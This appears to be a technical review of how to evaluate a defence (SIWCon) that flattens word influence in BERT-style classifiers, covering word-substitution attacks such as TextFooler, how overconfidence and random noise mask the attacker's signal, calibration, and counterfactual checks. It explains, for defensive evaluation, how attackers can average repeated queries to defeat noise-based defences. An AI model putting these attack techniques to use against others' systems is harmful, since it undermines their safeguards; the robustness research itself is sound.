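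| 1,821 (the whole SST2 test set) | ±1.8 points |
| 7,600 (the whole AG News test set) | ±0.9 points |

Wang and Lin argue for attacking whole test sets, as they did in their own benchmark. This is easy with short reviews. But on AG News, TextFooler averaged 317 queries per text against an undefended BERT, so attacking the whole test set would take about 2.4 million queries for each trained model.

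Using the same texts for every model narrows the margin at no extra cost. Suppose the undefended model labels 120 of 600 attacked texts correctly (20%) and the flattened model labels 150 correctly (25%). If each model had its own sample, the difference would be 5 points with a margin of 4.7. With a shared sample, the margin depends mainly on the texts where the models disagree. Write b for the number that only the flattened model gets right and c for the number that only the undefended model gets right:

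margin = 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

If b is 50 and c is 20, the margin is 2.7 points, so the gain is much more certain.

Neither formula covers differences between training runs, which can be much larger. Raina and colleagues tested several settings of DDi-AT, a form of adversarial training on embeddings. With one setting, accuracy under PWWS averaged 50.6%, plus or minus 21.2 points, so a single training run could have given almost any result from 30% to 70%.

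### Confidence as the attacker's signal

Black-box attacks such as TextFooler depend on drops in the probability of the correct label to rank words and choose replacements. If that probability hardly moves, the attack can't search effectively, even when a few replacements would change the label.

Scaling a classifier's scores can hide this signal without changing any predictions. In the earlier example, a review scores 2.0 for positive and 0.5 for negative, a gap of 1.5. Suppose replacing one word narrows the gap to 1.0. A second classifier is identical except that it multiplies every score by ten.

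| | Gap before and after | P(positive) before and after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 1.5, 1.0 | 81.8%, 73.1% | 8.7 points |
| Scores multiplied by ten | 15, 10 | 99.99997%, 99.995% | 0.0045 points |

Four such replacements would bring the gap below zero and flip the label in both classifiers, but an attacker can see progress only in the first.

Raina and colleagues compared TextFooler's word importance rankings for an ordinary model and for the same model with its scores scaled up, and found an average rank correlation of only 0.29. For PWWS it was 0.28. With two categories, scaling the scores can't change the order of the words' influence, so the low correlations probably come from rounding, since most words tie when nearly every probability rounds to 100%.

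Models can also become overconfident by accident. Some adversarial training methods, including DDi-AT, rescale every training update to the same length, a step called gradient normalisation. When Raina and colleagues added this step to ordinary training of DeBERTa on MR, the model's average confidence rose from 97.1% to 99.96% on clean texts and from 86.0% to 99.93% on attacked ones, probably because the updates no longer shrank as the model came to fit the data. Clean accuracy hardly changed, so an ordinary evaluation would not have revealed the problem.

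Their correction, temperature calibration, takes three steps:

1. The tester takes labelled texts that were not in the training set and finds the number T, called the temperature, that makes the probabilities fit the labels best when it divides all the model's scores. An overconfident model needs a T above 1.
2. The tester attacks the model with its scores divided by T.
3. The tester gives the altered texts to the original model and counts its errors.

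Dividing a model's scores by a positive temperature never changes which score is highest, so a text that fools the rescaled model also fools the original. This temperature is unrelated to the one in SIWCon's contrastive loss. The table gives DeBERTa's accuracy under attack on MR before and after the correction. PGD is another form of adversarial training on embeddings.

| Training | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
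|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 17.8% → 17.8% | 20.4% → 20.5% | 20.1% → 20.1% |
| Ordinary, scores scaled up afterwards | 89.0% | 54.4% → 17.8% | 59.3% → 20.5% | 65.6% → 21.6% |
| Ordinary, normalised gradients | 88.6% | 47.2% → 18.8% | 53.0% → 21.4% | 59.1% → 21.1% |
| PGD | 88.2% | 19.9% → 19.9% | 26.7% → 26.7% | 26.1% → 26.1% |
| PGD, normalised gradients | 88.6% | 58.0% → 17.7% | 64.5% → 25.2% | 67.0% → 25.7% |
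| DDi-AT | 87.9% | 56.5% → 18.4% | 61.1% → 23.1% | 66.7% → 22.9% |

Scaling up the scores tripled the ordinary model's apparent accuracy under TextFooler, although scaling doesn't change any text's label. Calibration removed the whole gain. It preserved the small real advantage of PGD without normalised gradients over ordinary training, so it doesn't penalise real gains. For the DDi-AT setting whose results varied widely between runs, calibration reduced accuracy under attack from 50.6% to 28.1% and the spread from 21.2 points to 2.1.

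The correction works less well on a model that gives every label a probability of about 50%. For a DeBERTa model deliberately made underconfident, fitting T to the labels still left measured accuracy under TextFooler at 21.9%, above the true 17.8%. Raina and colleagues recovered the true figure by instead choosing the T that made an attack on validation texts most successful. This takes much longer because the attack must be repeated for every value of T. Both methods need the model's raw scores, which a defender testing their own model always has.

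### Defences that hide the signal on purpose

In *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) present AdvFooler, a defence whose stated aim is to confuse the attacker's search. It adds fresh random noise to the input of every layer each time the model classifies a text. They show that, for small amounts of noise, the influence an attacker measures for a word is its true influence plus a random error that grows with the noise. In one news item, the noise made "Yesterday" look like the most influential word instead of "Airlines".

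AdvFooler needs no training and doesn't change what the model has learned. It lengthened classification time by only 2.6%. On IMDB, it raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 11.9% to 49.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.1% to 91.9%. TextFooler's average number of queries rose from 439 to 2,759.

The random errors average out to zero, so an attacker can reduce them by repeating each query and taking the mean. Ranking the words of a 44-word news item takes 45 queries. Repeating each one 25 times cuts the error to a fifth and takes 1,125 queries, about half the number that Li and colleagues allow for such a text. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test an attacker who averages repeated queries, or one who transfers altered texts from another model.

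Under a hard-label attack, which uses the model's predicted labels but not its probabilities, BERT's accuracy rose from 58.3% to between 78.8% and 85.7%, depending on the amount of noise. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, because the attack starts from a text that the model mislabels and moves back towards the original until the label is about to change, and noise is most likely to give a false answer near that point.

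The benchmark by Li and colleagues contains an even clearer case. SAFER works like RanMASK, except that it replaces random words with synonyms instead of hiding them. Both can combine the answers for a text's altered copies by averaging scores or counting votes. The table shows accuracy on news items under the TextFooler attack.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Averaged scores | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
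| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 78.6% |
| RanMASK, 5% of words hidden | 94.5% | 21.5% | 68.6% |
| RanMASK, 90% of words hidden | 91.7% | 37.9% | 47.9% |

When the copies vary little, nearly all of them vote the same way. A replacement that weakens the correct label then changes few or no votes, so the attacker gives up on that word. The difference between voting and averaging is smallest for RanMASK with 90% of words hidden, where the copies differ most. Li and colleagues expect voting to help in practice, but they recommend averaging the scores when testing whether a defence works.

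These gains are much larger than the few points an attacker loses by trying words in random order. Noise, voting and extreme confidence must therefore both spoil the ranking of words and prevent the attacker from telling which replacement does the most harm.

### Separating real robustness from a lost signal

Flattening could be mistaken for robustness in the same way. SIWCon has been tested against five attacks (TextFooler, DeepWordBug, PWWS, BAE and TextBugger), all of which rank words by influence. If SIWCon flattens influence as intended, deleting any word has about the same small effect, so the ranking is close to random. A random order weakens attacks only slightly, so this alone is unlikely to explain SIWCon's largest gains. But if SIWCon also made BERT overconfident, the overconfidence would hide the effect of each replacement from the attack, and accuracy under attack would rise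 much further.

An overconfident model would also pass a test for flatness that measures influence by changes in probability, as Zhan and colleagues' influence gap does. In the example above, the replacement lowers the probability by 0.087 in the ordinary classifier and by 0.000045 in the scaled one, so words in the scaled classifier appear to have almost no influence. Yet the same changes flip the label in both. A defender should therefore calibrate a model before measuring word influence as well as before attacking it.

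SIWCon's results fit this explanation in one respect. It gained more against DeepWordBug than against TextFooler, and so did the model that Raina and colleagues made overconfident. On the other hand, overconfidence barely protected their model against BAE, where accuracy rose only from 31.4% to 37.7%, and Zhan and colleagues found gains against BAE too. The pattern could also come from SIWCon's training on deletions. More tests are needed to tell these explanations apart:

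- **Random word order.** If the flattened model keeps its lead over the undefended one when the attack uses a random order, the lead does not come from a spoiled ranking. This test says nothing about replacements, so it needs calibrated models.
- **Full search on short texts.** The tester tries every allowed combination and looks only at the labels. For a 20-word review with ten permitted candidates per word, there are 200 versions with one change and 19,000 with two. This is the most reliable test for a small number of changes because confidence plays no part in it, but it soon becomes impossible for longer texts.
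- **Transferred examples.** The tester attacks the undefended model and gives the altered texts to the flattened one. If they fool it more often than a direct attack does, the direct attack was failing to find errors that exist.
- **Gradient attacks.** The tester uses the gradient of the gap between the two highest scores, because the gradient of the probability almost vanishes in an overconfident model. In the example with scores multiplied by ten, it is nearly 50,000 times smaller than in the ordinary classifier.
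- **Larger budgets.** The tester allows ten times as many queries without allowing more changed words. If the flattened model loses its lead, it was only slowing the attacker down.

A failed transfer attack is weak evidence of robustness. Raina and colleagues tested DDi-AT on texts that TextFooler had altered to fool an ordinary DeBERTa, and it still labelled 52.5% correctly. Attacking DDi-AT directly with TextFooler left accuracy at 56.5%, but calibration showed that the true figure was 18.4%. Texts transferred from BAE did less harm than a direct BAE attack. Different models make different mistakes, so texts altered to fool one model may not fool another, even one with many weaknesses of its own.

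Different attacks can succeed on different texts, so the safest way to combine their results is to count a text as robust only if it survives all of them. Suppose a model labels 540 of 600 texts correctly before any attack. One attack leaves 140 correct (23.3%) and another leaves 160 (26.7%), but only 80 (13.3%) survive both. The 13.3% is still an upper limit on robust accuracy, since a better attack might make the model mislabel more texts.

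No published work seems to have applied any of these five tests, or calibration, to SIWCon. Raina and colleagues list among their limitations that they did not test defences based on contrastive learning, the family to which SIWCon belongs. They claim only that nobody yet knows how much of the gain from such methods is real, not that the methods create an illusion.

*Single Word Change is All You Need* tests SP-Defense with a one-word attack that doesn't rank the words of the text and looks only for changed labels. The paper's robustness measure approximates a full search over single-word swaps. It estimates the share of text-and-word pairs in which swapping in the word can flip the text's label. For BERT, SP-Defense lowered this share from 22.8% to 16.9% on MR and from 28.6% to 7.5% on hate speech. The estimate stops after a run of failures, so it can miss flips, but it came very close to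 the exact figure when the researchers checked it on an undefended model.

The exact version, which tries every vocabulary word at every position, is practical for a small sample. It took an average of 415 seconds per film review and 720 seconds per news item on one graphics processor. At that speed, a defender could examine 100 reviews in about half a day for each trained model.

### Checking that the altered texts are valid

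An attack can also make a model look less robust than it is, because some altered texts no longer deserve their original label. *Single Word Change is All You Need* had people judge whether altered texts kept their original label and rate the texts' fluency and similarity to the originals on five-point scales.

| Attack | Film reviews: label kept | Similarity | News: label kept | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
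| TextFooler | 69% | 3.93 | 80% | 3.40 |
| CLARE | 83% | 3.96 | 82% | 3.37 |
| One-word attack | 93% | 4.02 | 87% | 3.47 |

TextFooler's film reviews did much worse here than in Jin and colleagues' study, where the judges' labels agreed 92% of the time. The similarity ratings are almost the same for all three attacks on film reviews, although nearly a third of TextFooler's altered reviews lost their label. Changing one word can reverse a review's verdict while the text still reads as very similar, so these ratings don't reveal the problem.

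Word substitutions that change a text's correct label can greatly lower the measured accuracy under attack. Suppose a model has 90% accuracy on clean text and 20% under TextFooler, so the attack flipped its prediction on 70 of every 100 texts. If 69% of those 70 kept their original label, about 48 are real errors, and people would label the other 22 differently. Counting those 22 as correct raises accuracy under attack from 20% to 42%. The true figure is probably in between, because an attacker who had to preserve the label might still have fooled the model on some of the 22.

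The share of altered texts that are valid may differ between models, which matters when comparing them. A model that is harder to fool forces the attacker to change more words and use worse replacements, so more of its apparent errors may be invalid. The defender should have people check altered texts from each model, without telling them which model each text fooled. With 100 texts per model and a valid share near 69%, the margin of error is about 9 points either way, so the check can detect a large problem but not a small difference.

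### Flattening beside other defences

Neither of the two shared benchmarks includes a method that trains models to spread influence evenly across words. Li and colleagues compared eleven defences in 2021, two years before SIWCon appeared. Wang and Lin tested seven defences and one of their own in 2025, and listed contrastive methods among those they had not explored.

Hoang and colleagues repeated many of the 2021 tests under the same four limits, so the 2021 results still help show how far such comparisons carry over. Both teams attacked BERT on 1,000 random texts per dataset. The table gives accuracy under TextFooler. ASCC, FreeLB and InfoBERT are forms of adversarial training that shift the embeddings.

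| Defence | News (AG News): Li and colleagues | News: Hoang and colleagues | Film reviews (IMDB): Li and colleagues | Film reviews: Hoang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1% | 36.8% | 10.3% | 11.9% |
| ASCC | 28.2% | 41.2% | 19.4% | 16.9% |
| FreeLB | 31.6% | 49.9% | 29.4% | 28.9% |
| InfoBERT | 31.8% | 47.5% | 19.2% | 25.3% |
| SAFER | 31.8% | 46.7% | 39.5% | 50.5% |
| RanMASK | 37.9% | 54.6% | 22.0% | 35.8% |

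On news, the undefended models differ by nearly 18 points between the two studies, far more than sampling error can explain, although the rules were nominally identical. The gains over the undefended model are much closer: FreeLB gained 12.5 points in one study and 13.1 in the other, and RanMASK gained 18.8 and 17.8. In both studies, RanMASK came first on news and SAFER came first on film reviews. Gains were less stable on IMDB, where RanMASK's was twice as large in the second study. Comparisons of SIWCon with these defences should therefore use gains measured under the same rules, and even those are only a rough guide.

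The best defence in the 2021 benchmark was FreeLB++, Li and colleagues' modification of FreeLB. They removed the limit on the length of the shifts and took more steps to find harmful ones. Accuracy under TextFooler reached 51.5% on news and 45.3% on film reviews, and clean accuracy rose slightly. FreeLB measures the length of the shift over the whole text, and according to the linear argument, training against such shifts should make word influence somewhat more even. The benchmark did not measure influence, so whether this contributed to the result is unknown.

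In Wang and Lin's 2025 benchmark, the most successful methods changed how confident the model became in training. The benchmark covered BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and BGE-M3, a more recent text embedding model with 567 million parameters. Without a defence, BGE-M3 was no safer than the older models, with 5.2% accuracy on MR under TextFooler. TTSO++, the method that did best there, raised accuracy to 41.9% by dividing the scores by a high temperature during training and adjusting the temperature for each text.

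| Training of BERT on MR | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.6% | 3.9% | 22.8% |
| PGD | 85.9% | 12.9% | 35.5% |
| Label smoothing, which asks for less than full confidence | 86.6% | 13.6% | 36.5% |
| Fixed high temperature | 86.0% | 35.3% | 43.1% |
| TTSO++ | 86.0% | 38.1% | 45.3% |

Some of these gains may come from attacks losing the signal they rely on. A model trained with its scores divided by ten learns to produce larger scores to compensate. If the finished classifier then skips the division, its probabilities become extreme, which misleads attacks. The main text of the benchmark describes no calibration before the attacks. Raina and colleagues, who proposed training at a high temperature, did calibrate. In their tests of DeBERTa on MR, high-temperature training raised accuracy under TextFooler from 18.8% to 26.8%, a real gain of 8 points.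 Wang and Lin report a gain of 38 points for the fixed-temperature version with the same kind of model, dataset and attack. The two teams used different temperatures, so calibration may not explain the whole difference, but it is the obvious thing to check.

High-temperature training is the most relevant alternative to flattening because it also needs no synonyms or altered texts. It adds only about 10% to training time, according to Wang and Lin, whereas SIWCon needs three to four times the usual computation. Flattening would have to show a clear advantage after calibration to justify the extra computation. Both methods classify texts much faster than defences that must classify many copies of each text. Hoang and colleagues found that an undefended BERT took 75 seconds to classify the IMDB test set, while RanMASK and SAFER each took about 1,750 seconds.

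Neither Raina and colleagues nor Wang and Lin included large language models in their attack tests, mainly because smaller trained classifiers were more accurate on clean texts. In the comparison by Raina and colleagues, Mistral-7B, given five worked examples in its prompt, was about as accurate as DeBERTa on film reviews (88.9% against 89.0%) and news (94.0% against 93.8%), but much less accurate at judging whether a sentence is grammatical (78.6% against 83.7%) and whether two sentences are paraphrases (76.2% against 87.5%). The large language models they considered date from 2023 and 2024, so low accuracy is no longer a good reason to leave current ones out, at least for sentiment and news.

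More recent work attacks large models, including the 2026 PivotAttack experiments on Qwen and Gemma, but no one seems to have tested a flattened one. TextFooler relies on the model's probabilities, so it would need adapting for a service that returns only a label, and a poor result for it there would prove little about the model's resistance. A defender with access to the model's parameters could attack the scores of the label words directly, then run a label-only attack to see how vulnerable the model is to outsiders.

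## Checking that the model still reacts to words that should matter

Accuracy under attack measures how well a model keeps its correct answers when an attacker makes changes that preserve the meaning. It doesn't measure whether the model still changes its answer when the meaning changes. This is a particular concern with flattening, because a model that barely reacts to losing any one word also barely reacts to losing "not".

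### One word that decides the label

A person would call "The film is not good" a negative review. SIWCon puts 40% of a text's words in each of its two groups, so each group has two words here. Suppose "not" and "good" have the largest gradient norms, "the" and "film" have the smallest, and the program deletes one word from each group.

| Deleted word | Shortened text | A person's label |
|---|---|---|
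| the | film is not good | Negative |
| film | The is not good | Negative |
| good | The film is not | Probably negative, but the verdict is missing |
| not | The film is good | Positive |

The contrastive loss always pulls the original towards the shortened text. This is harmless when the missing word is "the" or "film", but half of the draws from the influential group delete "not", which trains the model to represent a negative review and a positive one alike. The loss uses no labels, so it can't distinguish these deletions from harmless ones. The ordinary loss works against this effect, because the training data also contains positive reviews that call a film good.

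Training may reach a compromise between the two losses. Suppose the model at first gives "negative" a probability of 0.90 for the full sentence and 0.05 without "not", so the word's influence is 0.85. After flattening, the probabilities might be 0.60 and 0.45. The influence is now 0.15, and both labels are still correct, so clean accuracy has not changed. But an attacker now needs to lower the probability by just over 10 points to change the full sentence's label, compared with just over 40 before.

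Deleting words at random barely reduces the problem. The random version of SIWCon makes two shortened texts, each with a one-in-five chance of losing "not". Over ten training steps, about four shortened texts would lack "not", compared with five under SIWCon.

### How flat a correct model can be

Suppose that removing the word w from a text reverses the correct label, and that there are only two labels. If a classifier gives the correct label a probability of at least c both with and without w, the probability of the original label must fall from at least c to at most 1 − c. Therefore

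influence of w ≥ 2c − 1

If a model classifies both texts correctly with 90% confidence, w must have an influence of at least 0.80. If no word may have an influence above 0.10, the model's confidence in the correct label is at most 55% on at least one of the two texts.

Replacing a word works similarly. The fall in probability equals the old word's influence minus the new word's, so at 90% confidence at least one of them must have an influence of 0.40 or more in size. If reversing the meaning takes d words and their effects add up, their average influence need only be (2c − 1)/d, which is 0.10 for eight words. A model with flat word influence can therefore still correctly label a long review that gives many reasons for its verdict, but not a five-word review that depends on "not".

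The conflict is stronger for methods that guarantee a label. RanMASK's guarantee covers any replacement word, even one that reverses the meaning. If it guarantees "negative" for "The film is not good" against one changed word, it must also label "The film is very good" negative. When RanMASK masks all but four words in each copy of a 44-word text, fewer than one copy in 150 shows both "not" and the word it negates.

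### Which tasks leave room for flattening

This check matters more for tasks where a small change to a text often reverses its correct label. *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell, 2021) treats this as a property of the task. It starts from functions that turn a string of bits into a single output. The sensitivity of such a function at a given string is the number of bits that change the output when flipped one at a time. If the function outputs whether the number of ones is even, flipping any bit changes the output, so the sensitivity at a ten-bit string is 10. If it outputs the majority value of eleven bits and all of them are ones, the sensitivity is 0, because flipping one bit doesn't change the majority.

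They extend the idea to text in four steps:

1. Choose a block of words in the text.
2. Have a language model rewrite the block in ten ways that fit the remaining words.
3. Have a strong classifier score each version from −1 to +1.
4. Take the variance of the scores as the sensitivity of that block.

The block sensitivity of the text is the highest total over all ways of dividing it into separate blocks:

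block sensitivity = largest possible sum of (variance for each block)

A block adds at most 1, which happens when half of its rewrites score +1 and half score −1.

In "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", every rewrite of a single adjective left the sentence positive, because the other adjectives limit which replacements fit. Only changing a longer phrase flipped the label, and the block sensitivity was 0.93. In "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", the language model could flip the label by replacing "funny" with "bleak", and changes to two other blocks could also flip it. The block sensitivity was 1.88.

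Hahn and colleagues estimated the average for 15 tasks. The table adds what this implies for flattening.

| Task | Estimated sensitivity | Room for flattening |
|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news item | No estimate | Probably the most, since many words usually point to the topic |
| Sentiment of a review | Low, mostly under 3 | Plenty in long, one-sided reviews, but little in short or mixed ones |
| Whether two questions are duplicates (QQP) | About as low as sentiment | Some for unrelated questions, but little for duplicates |
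| Entailment (RTE), paraphrase (MRPC) and what a pronoun refers to (WSC) | The highest of all | Very little |

The sensitivity estimate for sentiment rises quickly with length in very short sentences and then levels off. Longer reviews therefore have no more blocks that can flip the label, so flipping it probably takes changes to more words. Among 445 film sentences, sensitivity was higher for those that mixed positive and negative phrases. In entailment tasks, a short change in any of several places can reverse the answer. For example, when the premise is that Steve Jobs resigned from Apple and the hypothesis is that he worked at Apple, five separate blocks could flip the label. One was "Apple" in the hypothesis, which the language model changed to "Google".

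A high sensitivity estimate could simply mean that the classifier is easily fooled. To check this, Hahn and colleagues had people label the rewritten texts for film sentences and RTE. Sensitivities calculated from these labels correlated strongly with the original estimates (0.85 and 0.91), and RTE remained clearly more sensitive.

A highly sensitive model can give many words similar influence, but that influence can't be slight. In the function that checks whether a bit string has an even number of ones, every bit has the same influence, and it is the largest possible. A good entailment model could likewise spread influence over many words, but each of those words would need enough influence to change the answer.

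Hahn and colleagues also prove a limit for simple classifiers that score each run of k neighbouring words, average the scores and pass the average through a final step:

block sensitivity ≤ 2 × L² × C² × k²

C is the largest size of one run's score, and L is how steeply the final step responds. Halving C cuts the limit to a quarter, however long the text is, so shrinking every word's contribution in such a classifier also shrinks the range of tasks it can perform. The proof does not cover BERT.

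### Reacting too much and reacting too little

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, tested whether protecting a model against synonym substitutions makes it miss real changes in meaning. They call an altered text fickle if the model changes its answer even though the meaning is the same, and obstinate if the model keeps its answer even though the correct one has changed. They used SAFER, which replaces random words with near-synonyms at every training step, to train BERT and RoBERTa to judge entailment (MNLI) and detect duplicate questions (QQP).

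They then ran two attacks. The synonym attack replaces any number of words, in order of influence, and succeeds if the model changes its answer. The antonym attack replaces one word with its opposite and succeeds if the model keeps its answer. They used the antonym attack only on pairs labelled "entailment", "contradiction" or "duplicate", because an antonym rarely changes the other labels. In one pair, they changed "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" to "What's the sameness between analog and digital system?". BERT still labelled the changed question a duplicate of one about the difference, and its confidence rose from 92.2% to 97.6%.

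The table gives attack success rates against BERT, so lower is better. A2T is the fast form of adversarial training that the SP-Defense researchers used for comparison.

| Training | MNLI: clean accuracy | MNLI: synonyms | MNLI: antonyms | QQP: synonyms | QQP: antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% | 21.2% | 44.9% |
| A2T | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% | 14.7% | 36.3% |
| SAFER | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% | 4.8% | 50.1% |
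| Balanced adversarial training | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% | 15.7% | 16.2% |

SAFER made BERT much harder to fool with synonyms but raised the success rate of antonym attacks by 5 to 6 points. For RoBERTa on MNLI, the rise was 11 points. BERT's clean accuracy hardly changed, so an ordinary evaluation would have missed the problem. A low average sensitivity does not rule it out either. In QQP, changing one word rarely turns two unrelated questions into duplicates, which keeps the average low, but it can easily turn duplicates into non-duplicates.

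Chen and colleagues explain the trade-off by distance. Synonym training teaches a model to give the same answer to all texts within a certain distance of the original. Replacing five words with synonyms can move a text further from the original than replacing one word with an antonym, so a distance large enough to include the synonym version also includes the antonym version.

They conclude that A2T also makes models more vulnerable to antonyms, but their figures don't support this for BERT. With BERT, A2T barely changed the success rate of antonym attacks on MNLI and lowered it by nearly 9 points on QQP. With RoBERTa, the rate rose by 1 to 2 points, and these results probably come from single runs. So a model can gain some robustness to synonyms while losing little or none of its sensitivity to changes in meaning. The loss probably depends on how strongly the training pushes the model to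 keep the same answer when words are substituted.

The antonym figures also overstate the problem, because an antonym doesn't always change the label. For example, "The weather is bad, we should go out and have fun" still entails that we should do something outdoors. This affects all four models, so the differences between them are more reliable than the figures themselves. Chen and colleagues used a different attack, which added or removed negations, and found a trade-off on QQP but no significant one on MNLI.

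Their remedy, balanced adversarial training, pulls each text towards a version with synonyms and pushes it away from a version with antonyms. In the better of its two forms, the added loss is

λ × max(0, d(original, synonym version) + m − d(original, antonym version))

Here d is a cosine-based distance between representations, and the margin m is 1. If the synonym version is at a distance of 0.2 and the antonym version at 0.3, the loss is 0.9λ. Changing these distances to 0.1 and 0.8 lowers it to 0.3λ.

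For BERT on MNLI, this cut the success rate of antonym attacks from 57.5% to 34.3%, but it kept only about two fifths of SAFER's gain against synonym attacks. The antonyms in training came from the same dictionary as those in the attack, so the improvement is probably overstated. *CLINE* (2021) had already used texts with a changed meaning as negative examples in contrastive training, after noting that a model can miss a one-word change that turns a negative text positive.

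None of these experiments tested a flattened model. SIWCon may hurt performance more than SAFER on such tasks, because deleting an influential word changes the meaning more often than replacing it with a synonym. Zhan and colleagues tested SIWCon only on film reviews, where sensitivity is low, and suggest evaluating it on entailment later.

### Training for the opposite result

A year before SIWCon, its first author worked on Pathological Contrastive Training (PCT), a method with nearly the opposite aim. Zhan and colleagues wanted a model's confidence to fall when its input loses influential words, so that influence scores would explain the model's decisions. Like SIWCon, PCT ranks words by gradient and deletes some from each end of the ranking, but it treats the resulting texts differently.

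| Pair of texts | SIWCon | PCT |
|---|---|---|
| Original and version missing uninfluential words | Pulls together | Pulls together |
| Original and version missing influential words | Pulls together | Pushes apart |
| The two shortened versions | Pulls together | Pushes apart |

For BERT on MR, deleting influential words reduced the probability by an average of 0.064 without SIWCon and by 0.030 to 0.038 with it. PCT raised the average fall from 0.03 to 0.08, while clean accuracy stayed at 86.4%. The sizes of these changes are not comparable, because SIWCon's measure deletes up to 40% of the words and PCT's only 10%, but the changes go in opposite directions and each paper presents its own as a success.

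The PCT experiments also show that ordinary models already react too little to missing words. A recurrent network trained on AG News mostly stayed above 80% confidence after losing its 15 most influential words, about a third of an average item. On MR, where a review has roughly 20 words, Zhan and colleagues had to delete 15.2 words on average, starting with the most influential, before BERT changed its label. TextFooler changes BERT's label on the same dataset by replacing about three words.

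The comparison is rough, because the gradient ranking may miss important words and TextFooler searches for the most harmful replacements. Still, it suggests that BERT's main weakness is how it reacts to the words an attacker inserts, while SIWCon trains it to tolerate deletions, which it already does too well. PCT made the models' predictions easier to flip by deleting words. For the recurrent network on AG News, the number of deletions needed fell from 26.6 to 17.7. Zhan and colleagues tested PCT's accuracy and interpretability but did not test it against attacks, so its effect on robustness is unclear.

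The two aims are compatible when the text contains more evidence than the model needs. A model can keep its label when a long review loses a few words and become less confident when most of the review is gone, which is roughly what MASKER trains for. But deleting "not" from "The film is not good" removes only one word in five and reverses the meaning, so for short texts the share of missing words is not a safe guide to how the model should react.

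A better approach separates the cases by meaning. A model should keep its answer when an attacker swaps in a true synonym, change it when a swap reverses the meaning, and become less sure when the evidence disappears. Balanced adversarial training covers the first two cases. FLAT covers only the first, but it conflicts less with PCT than SIWCon does because Chen and Ji designed it to keep predictions based on important words. Deleting words can't by itself distinguish these cases, so a defender who wants to keep SIWCon could have a large language model label each shortened text and use only the texts that keep their original label. This would add computation and need testing.

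### The argument from spurious cues

A defender can reply that many influential words shouldn't be influential. Zhan and colleagues mention rumour-detection models that give prepositions extremely high influence. The entailment model that Du and colleagues studied relied too heavily on the second sentence of each pair. If words are influential because of accidents in the training data, reducing their influence should improve the model.

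Suppressing influential words helped in the maths experiments by Jiang and colleagues, but only when they suppressed only words that the model had classified as unnecessary. SIWCon does not filter words in this way.

Negation shows why a ranking isn't enough. Du and colleagues found negations among the words most strongly associated with labels in the entailment data, so "not" can be a spurious cue. But "not" also reverses a sentence's meaning, so lowering its influence everywhere would weaken the model's correct response to negation along with its reliance on the spurious cue.

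Flattening should reduce a word's influence only if a person would give the text the same label without that word. This is true of the rare quotation mark that Du and colleagues planted in their training data. Flattening with SIWCon would therefore be appropriate for that mark but wrong for "not". A defender could plant such a mark, train with and without flattening, and compare how much the influence of the mark and of "not" falls. The results would support the defender's argument if reliance on the mark fell much more than reliance on "not".

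Spurious cues can also make flattening word influence look safer for a task than it is. Hahn and colleagues expect such cues to lower the task's measured sensitivity, because they make the label predictable from a few simple features. A dataset with many spurious cues may therefore seem to have plenty of spare evidence that the real task lacks.

### Three checks to run

The defender should calibrate the undefended model, the flattened model and the version trained with random deletion, then run all three checks on each model.

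To build minimal pairs, the defender takes 200 random test texts and has people change as few words as possible in each to reverse its label. Other people then label the new texts without seeing the originals, and the defender drops any that they don't give the intended label. A large language model can draft the changes, but people should check them. The defender also needs a version of each text with the same number of words replaced by synonyms.

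The score should be the share of pairs in which the model labels both texts correctly. A model that ignores the changed word gets one text right in every pair, so its ordinary accuracy is 50% but its score on pairs is 0%. At a score of 80%, the margin of error for 200 pairs is about 5.5 points. The defender should also compare the average fall in probability for changes that reverse the meaning and for synonym swaps. If flattening reduces the average fall from 0.60 to 0.55 for reversed meanings and from 0.20 to 0.05 for synonyms, it has removed mostly unwanted influence. If the fall for reversed meanings drops to 0.15 instead, the model has become less responsive to both kinds of change.

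In several studies cited by *PairCFR*, training on such pairs did not always improve results on unfamiliar kinds of text, so a defender who later adds the pairs to the training data should keep a separate set for testing.

A negation test set should include sentences where "not" reverses a positive verdict ("not good"), ones where it reverses a negative verdict ("not bad"), and ones where it reverses nothing ("not only good but moving"). A model that treats "not" as a sign of a negative review gets the first kind right and the other two wrong. The defender should report the three scores separately, since an average could hide a drop in one of them.

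A model's confidence should fall at about the point where people can no longer label the text. To test this, the defender deletes 10%, 20%, 40% and 80% of the words from each of 100 texts, starting with the words that most influence the model, and asks people to label what remains or say that they can't tell. Each model needs its own 400 judgements, because models rank words differently. Experiments with input reduction showed that ordinary models already stay confident past this point. If flattening makes a model stay confident even longer, some of the gain in accuracy under attack may come from the model answering without evidence.
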